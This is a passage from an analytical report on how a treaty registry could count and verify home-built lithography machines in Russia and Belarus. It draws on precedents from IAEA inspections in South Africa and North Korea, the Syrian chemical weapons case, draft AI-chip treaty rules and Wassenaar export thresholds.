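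Reports differ on whether Ukraine's missile strike on Kremniy EL on 10 March 2026 destroyed Planar's equipment. Pozirk reports BELPOL's statement that it did, while Reform.news writes only that the equipment "may have been destroyed". A satellite image could show which roofs collapsed. To know whether the four steppers were underneath, an analyst would also need a plan of the building and evidence that nobody had moved them.

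### Testing a published figure

Simple arithmetic can sometimes expose a false claim. www1.ru gives the STP-350's throughput as 63 wafers an hour at 150 mm and 43 at 200 mm, and the machine's field measures 22 by 22 mm. The time per wafer is:

T = h + n × t

T is the total time per wafer, h is the time to load, align and unload it, n is the number of fields and t is the time to expose one field and move to the next.

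The time per wafer, T, is 57.1 seconds for the smaller wafer, at 63 wafers an hour, and 83.7 seconds for the larger, at 43 an hour. Dividing wafer area by field area gives about 36.5 fields on the smaller wafer and 64.9 on the larger. The extra 28.4 fields take an extra 26.6 seconds, so the time per field, t, is about 0.9 seconds. The smaller wafer's fields therefore take about 34 seconds, which leaves 23 seconds for handling.

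Both results are physically reasonable. If the stage has 0.3 seconds to travel 22 mm, it must accelerate at about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, which is easy for a precision stage. If the exposure takes half of the 0.9 seconds and the resist needs 200 millijoules per square centimetre, a plausible dose at this wavelength, the machine must deliver about 2 watts of light to the wafer, which seems achievable with a solid-state laser. The handling is slow compared with ASML's XT:400L, which takes only about 14 seconds for an entire 200 mm wafer, but one would expect that from a new builder.

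Counting fields by area is a simplification, because plants don't always print the incomplete fields at the edge. Counting only whole fields, about 26 on the smaller wafer and 52 on the larger, gives 1.0 seconds per field and 31 seconds of handling, which doesn't change the conclusion.

This makes the published figures plausible, but the test is weak. With two figures and two unknowns, the equations always have a solution, so the test can only rule out figures that give physically impossible times. If ZNTC had quoted 30 wafers an hour at 200 mm, the handling time would have been negative, and at least one figure would have been wrong. Any figure from about 36 to 62 would have given positive times, although those near the top imply impossibly fast exposures. ZNTC could also have calculated both figures from a design without ever running the machine at that speed.

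A third figure would be a better test. On the same assumptions, the machine should process 84 to 94 wafers an hour at 100 mm, the size its first customer, Mapper, uses. If Mapper reports a very different number, either the published figures or these assumptions are wrong.

### "Created", "accepted", "sold" and "delivered"

Russian announcements often fail to distinguish these stages. In April 2026, www1.ru reported that ZNTC had started selling the STP-350, eight months before the first planned handover. *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (CNews, 2026) links to a September 2025 CNews story whose web address contains the Russian for "Russia began supplying". According to the 2026 article, the first delivery was still 15 months away when that story appeared.

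A count of machines sold or accepted may include some that are unfinished. ZNTC takes payment in advance, so it can sell a machine that does not yet exist. The ministry can also accept one stage of a contract without receiving a finished stepper, as it did for the 130 nm machine in August 2026.

A registry could use a scale like this one:

| Stage | What has happened | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
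|---|---|---|---|
| Created | the builder has assembled a prototype | an official's speech | a transport notice, or an outsider who has seen the machine |
| Accepted | whoever paid for development has approved the complete machine | a press release | a signed certificate with test results |
| Sold | a buyer has signed a contract | the maker's statement that sales have begun | the contract, or confirmation from the buyer |
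| Delivered | the machine is at the buyer's plant | unnamed sources | a handover certificate with a serial number |
| In production | the plant regularly makes chips with it | the plant's own statement | service logs and measurements of wafers |

Evidence counts as moderate if two weak sources agree and neither depends on the other. There is strong evidence that the electron-beam prototypes were created. The evidence that ZNTC has sold two STP-350s is moderate, because a ZNTC manager's public remark agrees with CNews' unnamed sources. There is no evidence yet that either machine has been delivered. Even the claim that the complete 130 nm stepper has been created rests mainly on statements by officials and the builder. If the contract is genuine, there is strong evidence that Planar sold four steppers to Kremniy EL, but the evidence that they were delivered depends on BELPOL's account.

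### How well did Western intelligence judge Soviet equipment?

Western governments had the same problem with Soviet chipmaking, even though they had spies and secret satellites as well as open sources. Their broad judgments look sound, but their estimates of the gap between Soviet and Western chipmaking were rough.

Outsiders were probably best at tracking imports. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* concluded that Western equipment had been very important, and perhaps crucial, to Soviet progress in making chips. US intelligence could sometimes itemise these imports. It counted ten mask aligners among the equipment the Soviet Union had obtained illegally in one year in the early 1970s, and more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment over about a decade.

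Western suppliers' records and criminal cases could help with this kind of count. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology* reported that a Spanish company, Piher, had agreed to pay a $1 million fine for illegal exports between 1979 and 1982. A stepper built in Minsk for a Soviet plant would have left no such records in the West, so the agencies probably knew less about Soviet-made machines.

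Estimates of the overall gap varied. In the mid-1980s, US officials put the Soviet lag in microelectronics at four to six years. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reported that Western experts generally believed Soviet information technologies were five to ten years behind, or more. The two estimates cover different things, but a range of four to ten years is wide in an industry that introduced a new chip generation every few years. A National Academies panel that reviewed the intelligence confirmed that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology was massive and often effective, but acknowledged that analysts needed judgment and intuition to fill gaps in the information.

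The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) is the most careful of these assessments. It gives separate dates for when each type of Soviet microprocessor entered initial series production and full-volume production, and marks some dates as best estimates. It also says that a Soviet counterpart to an American chip seldom approached the original's performance. Both points are useful when reading announcements about Russian steppers.

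The same paper predicted that the Soviet Union would copy Western advances eagerly but might lose ground to the West, and perhaps even to newly industrialised countries. That proved right, since Taiwan and South Korea now make leading chips and Russia does not. But the Soviet Union collapsed four years later, so the forecast may have been right partly for reasons the analysts did not foresee.

The agencies' record supports trusting outside judgments about a programme's general level and its dependence on imports, but it gives much less reason to trust a precise count of domestic machines. It doesn't show how accurately the agencies could count Soviet lithography machines. To measure their error, a historian would need a reliable Soviet inventory, and none appears to be public.

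### What open sources cannot settle

The number of machines is uncertain even for old models. Planar had delivered more than 20 of its 800 nm steppers to Russia by 2022. The four in the Kremniy EL contract may or may not be included in that total, and the missile strike may have destroyed them. Russia could therefore have more than 16, more than 20 or more than 24 left, minus any that plants have scrapped.

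Unsold machines add to the uncertainty. iSANS's *Military industry is the optimal path for Belarusian microelectronics* found no sign in open data that Planar makes comparable chips itself, which suggests most of its steppers go to customers. But Planar has a demonstration centre, which Ковалевский visited in 2022, and equipment there might never appear in a sales contract.

Outsiders need physical evidence to determine a machine's real overlay. An inspector could have the machine print two layers on several wafers, measure the misalignment at many points, and repeat the test weeks later. Without access to the machine, a laboratory could cut open a finished chip and see how well its layers line up. It would still have to find out which machine printed them, since Russian plants also use ASML equipment.

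Uptime, the share of the time that a machine is fit to run, is just as hard to observe. At 43 wafers an hour and 25 exposures per wafer, an STP-350 running 30% of the time would finish about 4,500 wafers a year. At 90% it would finish about 13,600. Purchases of spare parts might suggest which figure is closer, but a plant may buy parts because it uses the machine heavily or because the machine keeps breaking down. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* found that Soviet computers often worked below capacity because of poor installation support and delayed maintenance, so it would be unwise to assume that a new Russian stepper runs as reliably as a Western one.

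Classified customers leave the most serious gap in what outsiders know, because outsiders cannot tell how many they are missing. Planar supplied Kremniy EL with dozens of machines over about three years, and the details became public only because somebody leaked the contracts. Other plants could have received equipment under contracts that nobody leaked.

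## How have inspectors checked first declarations in other treaties?

Inspectors can often confirm that what a state declares is true, but establishing that it has left nothing out is much harder. In South Africa, this took inspectors about two years, with the government's full cooperation. In North Korea, they found contradictions within about two months but never established the full history. In Syria, they were still finding undeclared weapons more than 12 years after the country joined the chemical weapons treaty.

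### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state lists ten lithography machines and has those ten plus an eleventh, its declaration is correct but incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, tries to confirm that declarations are both correct and complete, according to a background text published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

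Inspectors can test correctness by sampling. If ten entries on a list of 100 are false, checking 20 at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one. But even checking all 100 would not reveal a machine missing from the list, so inspectors also need outside evidence, such as old production records, physical samples, interviews or intelligence.

### South Africa: reconstructing 15 years of production

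South Africa's inspection agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and six weeks later the government declared its nuclear material and sites. The most sensitive item was highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. A pilot plant had produced it between 1978 and 1989, but the relevant part of the plant was gone by the time inspectors arrived. They could weigh the uranium South Africa showed them, but they also had to work out how much the plant had made in total.

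The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors checked South Africa's first declaration. South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. It then added electricity data from 1980 onwards, accounts of imports and transfers, and its own past estimates of missing material. The rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but many records survived from the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked some at random and concentrated on periods when production had changed. They also analysed many samples of the uranium.

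The central test was a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Apart from losses, what goes into a plant must come out:

F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the weights of the feed, the enriched product and the depleted waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contains 711 kg of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.4% uranium-235, the plant can make about 347 kg of 90% enriched product, which contains 312 kg of uranium-235. The other 399 kg is in the waste. A 5% error in measuring the uranium-235 in the waste would therefore make the total 20 kg too high or too low, which is close to the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

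The pilot plant's uranium accounts did not balance at first. Its managers had never set up a formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, because it was worth so little. Inspectors made four more visits and went back through the records of particular periods and shutdowns. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that by September 1993 they had narrowed the gap enough to find it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. The agency had by then carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections.

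On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. It had built six, plus parts of a seventh. The inspectors had visited the intended test site in the Kalahari desert in 1992, taken samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test. Their 1992 report does not mention the two test shafts that South Africa had dug there in the 1970s.

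Even so, the declaration may have been complete. South Africa had returned the weapons' uranium to its civilian stock before the agreement took effect, and the declaration only had to cover existing material and facilities, not past weapons work. A registry of lithography machines could have the same gap. If it covered only working machines, a state could take a stepper apart shortly before the deadline, leave it off the registry and still comply.

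Some of the history of South Africa's weapons programme cannot be recovered. Officials had finished destroying the programme's documents the day before the announcement, although some archive records and logbooks survived. Inspectors found that identification numbers on the remaining components matched those logbooks. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, and the balance for a second enrichment plant was still unresolved. In the *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, the head of the IAEA acknowledged that categorical statements were impossible in this kind of work.

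### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and it showed inspectors the plutonium and the liquid waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to appear that July. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste did not match each other as products of a single round of separation.

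Samples can reveal this because plutonium carries traces of its past. The mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Laboratories can also estimate when a plant last purified the plutonium, because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years:

R = 2^(t / 14.3) − 1

R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, and t is the number of years since purification removed the americium. After two years there are about 10 americium-241 atoms for every 100 plutonium-241 atoms, and after three years about 16. A state that claims one campaign in 1990 therefore has trouble explaining material of several different ages.

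The IAEA asked to see two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 North Korea allowed a brief visit to one, where officials saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had an underground level they had not seen. The agency's head recalled that the other site had been covered and landscaped that autumn. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

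Inspectors could also use the reactor's fuel to reconstruct its history, because measuring selected rods could show how long they had been there. In May 1994 the agency's head, Hans Blix, warned that North Korea had unloaded almost half the fuel in a way that prevented the full range of checks (Los Angeles Times, 1994). He expected that within days it would no longer be possible to select and set aside rods for measurement.

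The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. In 1993 the IAEA could say only that undeclared plutonium might amount to grams or kilograms. About a decade later it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. It lost all access in April 2009, according to an agency report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

Inspectors from the same agency worked in South Africa and North Korea at almost the same time, and both teams compared samples with records. The outcomes seem to have differed mostly because of access and cooperation.

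### An exemption that nobody could check

Many states have little or no nuclear material. From 1974 the IAEA offered them a small quantities protocol, which was added to a state's inspection agreement and suspended most of the agreement's requirements. A state qualified if its holdings were below set limits and it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. By June 2005 the IAEA's board had approved the protocol for 90 states.

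These states did not have to submit a first declaration of their material, so inspectors had nothing to test. A state was excused from reporting because it had little material, but without reports or inspections the agency could not confirm that this was true. A state that decided to build a new facility also did not have to share the design at that point. According to the Arms Control Association, it only had to give six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material.

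The board changed the standard text on 20 September 2005. The IAEA lists three effects:

- States that have a nuclear facility, or plan one, can no longer use the protocol.
- States must submit a first report on their nuclear material and early design information on any planned facility.
- The agency can carry out inspections.

The new text did not automatically replace the old one, so the IAEA had to ask states with existing protocols to amend them or give them up. It counted 76 states with protocols in force in 2005. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) records three more amendments to operating protocols in 2018, 13 years after the board's decision. The amount of material that went unreported under the old text is unknown, though it may have been very small.

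A registry that excused small lithography programmes from reporting would create a similar gap that would be slow to close. The rule on early design information also matters, because Russia's 130 nm stepper was due to take nearly five years from contract to acceptance tests. If states had to declare a machine only six months before its first use, the registry would lose more than four years of warning.

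### Syria: a declaration amended 20 times

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. It declared 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the convention, has verified that all 27 facilities were destroyed. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

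But the declaration was far from complete. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues raised since 2014, of which only seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

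Inspectors gained access to much more evidence after Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including the type of rocket used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

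The new government is cooperating, but obstacles remain. The OPCW has information on more than 100 possible sites besides the 26 that Syria declared, and its teams visited just over 20 between March 2025 and May 2026, with a break for security reasons. At that pace, the rest would take about six more years. Evidence can also disappear. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a reported location before the OPCW could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

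In July 2026, governments restored the treaty rights that Syria had lost in 2021, before its declaration was complete (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to the Syrian state agency (cited in Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

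### How far do these methods carry over to lithography machines?

Baker, who has proposed adapting nuclear accounting to AI chips and the machines that make them, finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, unlike the weaker systems before them. The IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments made it easier for the agency to investigate suspect sites. If inspectors visited only the machines listed in a lithography registry, they could miss secret machines in the same way.

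Baker's optimism about AI treaties applies mainly to cutting-edge chips, which could carry built-in verification mechanisms. A domestically built stepper would have no such mechanism unless its builder added one, and the builder may also be the only source of records about it. Inspectors in South Africa also relied on the state's own records, but they could check those records against the uranium. Inspectors of a lithography machine would have weaker evidence to check records against.

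| Evidence in the earlier cases | Nearest equivalent for a home-built machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of uranium-235 | Lenses made, compared with those installed, spare or scrapped | A missing lens may simply have been scrapped |
| Electricity records | Laser pulse counts or hours of operation | The plant keeps the counters and can replace the laser |
| Plutonium and waste samples | Distortions in patterns on printed wafers | The state may choose which wafers inspectors see |
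| Weapon logbooks and part numbers | Assembly records and serial numbers | The builder can leave a machine out of both |
| Interviews with former experts | Interviews with engineers and service staff | Staff may be afraid to speak |

The wafers are the most promising substitute for a chemical trace. Each lens leaves its own distortions, so inspectors could in principle print test wafers on each declared machine and compare them with other wafers from the plant. A pattern that matched none of the machines would suggest an undeclared one. But engineers can adjust a lens, and later processing also distorts the wafer, so a mismatch would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that there was an undeclared machine. Inspectors would also learn little from this method about a machine that had not yet printed anything.

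Production figures would help a registry less than they helped inspectors in South Africa. Those inspectors wanted to count uranium, and the plant's capacity limited how much it could have made. A registry would count lithography tools, and chip output is a poor guide to how many there are, as Integral's chip exports to Russia illustrate.

Lithography machines, like missiles, are easier to count than uranium because they are whole objects, while small amounts of uranium can be lost in pipes. Baker describes how, under American and Soviet arms treaties, each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles, and the other checked the declaration by satellite and on-site inspection. Radar could also track missile test flights, but steppers are tested indoors. Planar's workshops also make other precision optical equipment that could leave in similar crates.

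A stepper's large size also does less than one might expect to keep the count accurate, because its owner can store it as separate modules. The IAEA team in South Africa faced a similar problem with weapon components. It treated a part as destroyed only if, among other things, restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. By that standard, a dismantled stepper with an intact lens would still count, because the lens is probably among the hardest parts to replace. The agency recorded South Africa's unfinished seventh weapon separately from the six complete ones, which is a useful precedent for half-built machines.

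Commercial secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than Baker's comparison suggests. Baker argues that states have accepted similar intrusions before, since almost all of them disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing a location, though, does not expose trade secrets such as how to make a lens. Inspectors could count machines without opening them, but to judge what a state can build, they would have to enter the workshops where those secrets are kept.

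Suppliers' names are especially sensitive. South Africa kept secret who had sold it some of its uranium, so inspectors never saw the shipping documents, but they could still analyse the material. For home-built machines, purchases of glass, lasers and bearings may be the best outside evidence of how many exist, and a sanctioned builder has a strong reason to hide those purchases. Customs data would not make up for the missing purchase records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture as a way to evade customs monitoring of AI hardware. It also suggests rewarding whistleblowers and interviewing employees regularly, which may be more useful here, since a leak revealed Planar's sales to Kremniy EL.

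The consequences of an error also differ greatly. Twenty kilograms of missing highly enriched uranium could be most of the uranium needed for a bomb, while a missing Russian 350 nm stepper would barely affect the supply of AI chips. Baker expects states to be less willing to pay for intrusive checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, and few would fund 150 inspections to find an old stepper. An uncertain count of such machines is probably acceptable in a registry, but a machine that could print the critical layers of modern AI chips would need checks closer to the South African standard.

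## How could a registry set and maintain a baseline for a small programme?

A registry could start with a short record for each machine, give the total as a range, and send inspectors first to the few workshops that assemble the machines. For ZNTC's STP-350 stepper, public evidence supports a count of zero to four, and a single visit would probably narrow that range more than further reading would. Treaty researchers have drafted rules for declaring, moving and scrapping AI chips, and many of those rules would suit lithography machines. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for machines that a state builds for itself, so any step below without a named source is a suggestion.

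### Borrowing the rules for AI chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each member 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups of AI chips, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect states to bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they join, leaving inspectors to search for any that remain hidden.

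| Step | Rule for AI chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Suggested rule for home-built lithography machines |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | within 120 days | the same, including prototypes, half-built machines and spare lenses |
| Updates | at least every 90 days | yearly, plus notice of any change within 30 days |
| Moves | 14 days' notice, approval, and a chance for inspectors to watch | 30 days' notice, so that inspectors can see the machine before its owner packs it |
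| Scrapping | a broken chip counts as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction | the same, with the lens as a separate item |

Updates every 90 days would be excessive for a programme this small. ZNTC quotes 18 months to build and deliver a stepper, so it would file about six reports in that time, most of them showing no change.

The draft also bans owners from salvaging parts of scrapped chips without permission. A similar ban on machine parts would make it harder for Russian plants to keep their old ASML machines running, because they use second-hand parts. A registry could allow salvage but track each lens, because lenses are hard to replace.

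For the first visit, Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs no new technology. Inspectors go to the site, count the chips and set up cameras. At a stepper workshop they would also count half-built machines, attach tamper-evident tags and print test wafers. Registry staff should write down their own estimate before they open the state's declaration, or they may unconsciously adjust the estimate to match it.

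### A sample record

The STP-350's record might look like this today, with a separate confidence grade for each line. The grades follow the same rule as the evidence scale for announcements.

| Item | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | ZNTC, with Planar | moderate |
| Serial number | not public | none |
| Light source | 365 nm solid-state laser, maker unnamed | weak |
| Numerical aperture | not public; about 0.45 by calculation | weak |
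| Field | 22 × 22 mm | weak |
| Overlay | about 90 nm, test conditions unknown | weak |
| Throughput | 63 wafers an hour (150 mm) or 43 (200 mm) | weak |
| Wafer size | 150 and 200 mm | weak |
| Location | Zelenograd (prototype) | moderate |
| Status | development accepted; two machines sold; no delivery reported | moderate |

Many of these grades are low even though several outlets have published the same figures. For example, www1.ru's *With a resolution of 350 nm* (2025) and Tom's Hardware both give the field size, but both seem to have got it from ZNTC. Tom's Hardware also reports that the machine passed official inspections, so somebody other than the builder has probably measured it. The registry should ask for that test report first.

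Inspectors could read the serial number and time a batch of wafers in an afternoon. The numerical aperture is harder to check, and a state has more reason to understate it, because a higher aperture allows finer features. Test prints can establish only a minimum. A lens that prints 350 nm features with 365 nm light must have an aperture of at least 0.26 (0.25 × 365 / 350), but its full aperture could be much higher if the operators are not using all of it.

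Inspectors would therefore have to measure the light itself. For a lens working in air:

NA = sin θ

θ (theta) is the angle between the centre and the edge of the cone of light that reaches the wafer. An aperture of 0.45 corresponds to about 27 degrees and an aperture of 0.64 to about 40 degrees. That difference should be easy to measure, provided the inspectors make sure that the lens is fully open.

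### Counting the machines

The registry can track the total with a simple balance:

machines now = machines at the start + built + imported − exported − scrapped

Each term needs a low and a high figure. The lowest possible total combines the low figures for machines gained with the high figures for machines lost, and the highest total does the reverse. For the STP-350, counting from the end of development in December 2024:

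| Term | Low | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | ZNTC had a prototype; it or Planar might have had another |
| Built | 0 | 2 | ZNTC may have finished one or both of the machines it has sold |
| Imported | 0 | 0 | treats Russia and Belarus as one programme |
| Exported | 0 | 0 | no reported export |
| Scrapped | 0 | 1 | ZNTC may have dismantled a prototype |
| **Now** | **0** | **4** | |

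The true number is most likely one or two. Zero would mean that ZNTC took apart its only prototype before finishing another machine, and four would require a second prototype that nobody has reported. If the prototype becomes the first customer's machine, ZNTC could report one machine scrapped and another built. The total would still be right, but the registry would lose track of that machine's history unless the lens had been tagged.

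Russia's other machines need separate balances. There may be more than 20 old Planar steppers in the country and an unknown number of ASML machines. In a single national total, the uncertainty about the ASML machines would hide any change in the number of STP-350s.

The balance also gives a rough forecast. If a workshop has room for k machines at once and each takes 18 months, it can finish at most k / 1.5 machines a year. With two places, ZNTC could complete up to four machines in three years, and the range would grow from 0–4 to 0–8. With six places, it could complete up to 12, and the range would be 0–16. The low end stays at zero because ZNTC might get no more orders.

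An inspector could count the places in one visit, but should also ask how long each machine occupies one. The 18 months is the time ZNTC quotes to customers, and much of it may be spent waiting for the lens. If a machine spends only six months in the workshop, two places are enough for 12 machines in three years, as long as the lenses arrive. Lens supply would then limit output, and the registry would learn more from the workshop that makes the lenses, which is probably Planar's.

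How much these differences matter depends on the model. On generous assumptions, even 16 STP-350s could make chips equivalent to only about 300 H100s a year. For the 130 nm stepper, the difference between four and 12 machines would be equivalent to about 10,000 H100s a year.

### The Wassenaar line

A registry covering only the more capable machines could borrow a definition from the common export control lists agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that includes Russia. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes the arrangement's purpose as promoting transparency and responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement does not register machines or limit what a state builds for itself.

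The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) carries the Wassenaar entry for lithography machines. The entry covers steppers and scanners that use light or X-rays if the wavelength is shorter than 193 nm or the "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF) is 45 nm or less:

MRF = λ × K / NA

This is the usual resolution formula with K fixed at 0.35. Resolution depends partly on a plant's skill, and fixing K removes that factor from the calculation, so two inspectors who agree on the wavelength and the aperture must get the same answer.

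However, the 45 nm limit is weak. A machine using 193 nm light would need a numerical aperture of at least 1.50 to reach it. A lens's numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid in front of it, and water's index at this wavelength is about 1.44. The limit therefore cannot cover any scanner that uses water immersion, even though chipmakers made the first 7 nm chips on such machines. In practice, the entry mainly covers EUV.

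In November 2025 the European Union added a stricter entry of its own. It sets K at 0.25, so a 193 nm machine needs an aperture of only 1.07 to reach 45 nm, but it covers only machines that also have an overlay of 1.50 nm or better. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of slides on the change, gives ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines as an example. It also mentions a proposal for the EU to add items itself where the wider group has left gaps because decisions were delayed or blocked.

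The table applies both entries to Russia's machines, with estimated apertures, and to a leading immersion scanner.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | MRF, K = 0.35 | MRF, K = 0.25 | Wassenaar entry | EU's stricter entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-350 | 365 nm | 0.45 | 284 nm | 203 nm | no | no |
| 130 nm stepper | 193 nm | 0.64 | 106 nm | 75 nm | no | no |
| 90 nm scanner (planned) | 193 nm | 0.92 | 73 nm | 52 nm | no | no |
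| Leading immersion scanner | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm | no | yes, if overlay is 1.50 nm or better |
| First 11.2 nm machine (planned) | 11.2 nm | 0.12 | 33 nm | 23 nm | yes | yes |

Neither entry would cover any of the conventional machines that Russia has built or is planning, but both would cover the small research machine that Chkhalo's institute hopes to build, simply because of its wavelength.

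The entry sets separate tests for other equipment. It covers imprint tools, which press a pattern into the coating, if they can make features of 45 nm or less. It also covers electron-beam machines that write directly on wafers if the beam is no wider than 15 nm or the overlay error is below 27 nm. ZNTC's 150 nm electron-beam system would probably fall outside that test, though its overlay is not public. Lace's helium-atom machine does not seem to be covered by the entry at all.

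These values come from the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reports that Wassenaar published a newer list on 5 December 2025, so treaty drafters should check the current wording.

### Which machines should a registry cover?

Registering every machine would avoid arguments about definitions, and a state could not evade registration by understating a machine's numerical aperture. But ASML alone sells hundreds of machines a year, and plants keep old ones for decades. Inspectors would spend most of their time on equipment that has almost no bearing on AI.

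Registering only machines above a performance line would be much cheaper, but the registry would have no record of a programme until one of its machines crossed the line. The nuclear exemption for states with little material had the same flaw. If the registry used the Wassenaar line, Russia could develop steppers for a decade and first appear in the registry with an EUV machine.

The best compromise seems to be a light declaration below the threshold and full registration above it. The declaration could be one page a year listing each machine's builder, serial number, wavelength, aperture, location and status, with occasional random visits. Full registration would add measured overlay and throughput, cameras, and approval for every move.

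The right threshold for full registration depends on how much AI training the treaty allows. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, chips from a 130 nm plant could matter, so full registration could apply to machines with an MRF of 130 nm or less, calculated with K at 0.35. That would cover 193 nm machines with a numerical aperture of at least 0.52 and 248 nm machines with at least 0.67. It would almost certainly include ZNTC's second stepper and leave the STP-350 on the light list.

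With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, the registry could use the EU's stricter entry without the overlay condition. An engineer can improve overlay with new sensors or software that an inspector may not notice, whereas changing the wavelength or the aperture requires major new hardware. In either case, the definition should also include any other method of printing circuits, so that it covers atom beams.

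A treaty should not tie its line automatically to the Wassenaar list, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia could block a change aimed at its own machines. Scher and colleagues offer a faster model for some of their treaty's other limits. The head of the technical body could change these limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse unless the Executive Council approved it within 30 days.

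The registry could also phase in its requirements. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might declare the largest data centres within 10 days and smaller ones over the following month, but warn that a staged start gives states more opportunity to hide chips. That risk seems acceptable for old steppers, so a registry could register EUV and immersion machines first and allow a year for the rest.

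### What should reopen a baseline?

Some changes should trigger a new check before the next yearly declaration:

- **A new or more powerful light source.** Switching the STP-350 to 193 nm light, for example, would cut its MRF from 284 to 150 nm.
- **A new lens or a scanning stage.** Either could put the builder within reach of a finer node.
- **300-millimetre wafers.** The machine could then work in a modern plant, where even a coarse stepper can print some layers of advanced chips.
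- **A first export.** The buyer's state may have declared that it has no machines, and the builder's state has shown that it can supply others.
- **More places to assemble machines.** Going from two places to six triples the most a workshop can build.
- **A plant's bankruptcy or a default on its loans.** NM-Tech has pledged its ASML machines as security, so a lender could end up selling them.

The registry need not rebuild its baseline each time something changes. A new laser affects the record of one model, and a new workshop affects the figure for machines built. A lower treaty limit on AI training changes none of these figures, but it could move a whole class of machines from the light list to full registration.

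ZNTC would face the first of these checks soon, because it plans to start producing the 130 nm stepper in 2027, according to www1.ru. Inspectors who set a baseline in early 2027 might therefore have to reopen it within a year.

### Joint programmes

Shared production makes it unclear which state has built a machine. If Planar ships a nearly complete stepper from Belarus to Zelenograd and ZNTC adds the laser, Belarus and Russia might both report it as built, or neither might. The registry could count the machine in the state where it first prints a wafer and have both states file the same serial number.

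Russia and Belarus should also report every lens, stage and complete machine that crosses their border. Belarus's reported exports to Russia should match Russia's reported imports from Belarus, and inspectors could ask about any difference. These reports would partly replace the customs records that the two countries' customs union does not produce, but they would not expose a transfer that both states had agreed to hide.

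If Belarus stayed outside the treaty, the imports line could no longer be zero. The transfer rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues apply to members that sell or transfer equipment, so they would not clearly cover a Russian purchase from a non-member. A registry should require members to declare their purchases as well as their sales.

### States with nothing to declare, and states outside the treaty

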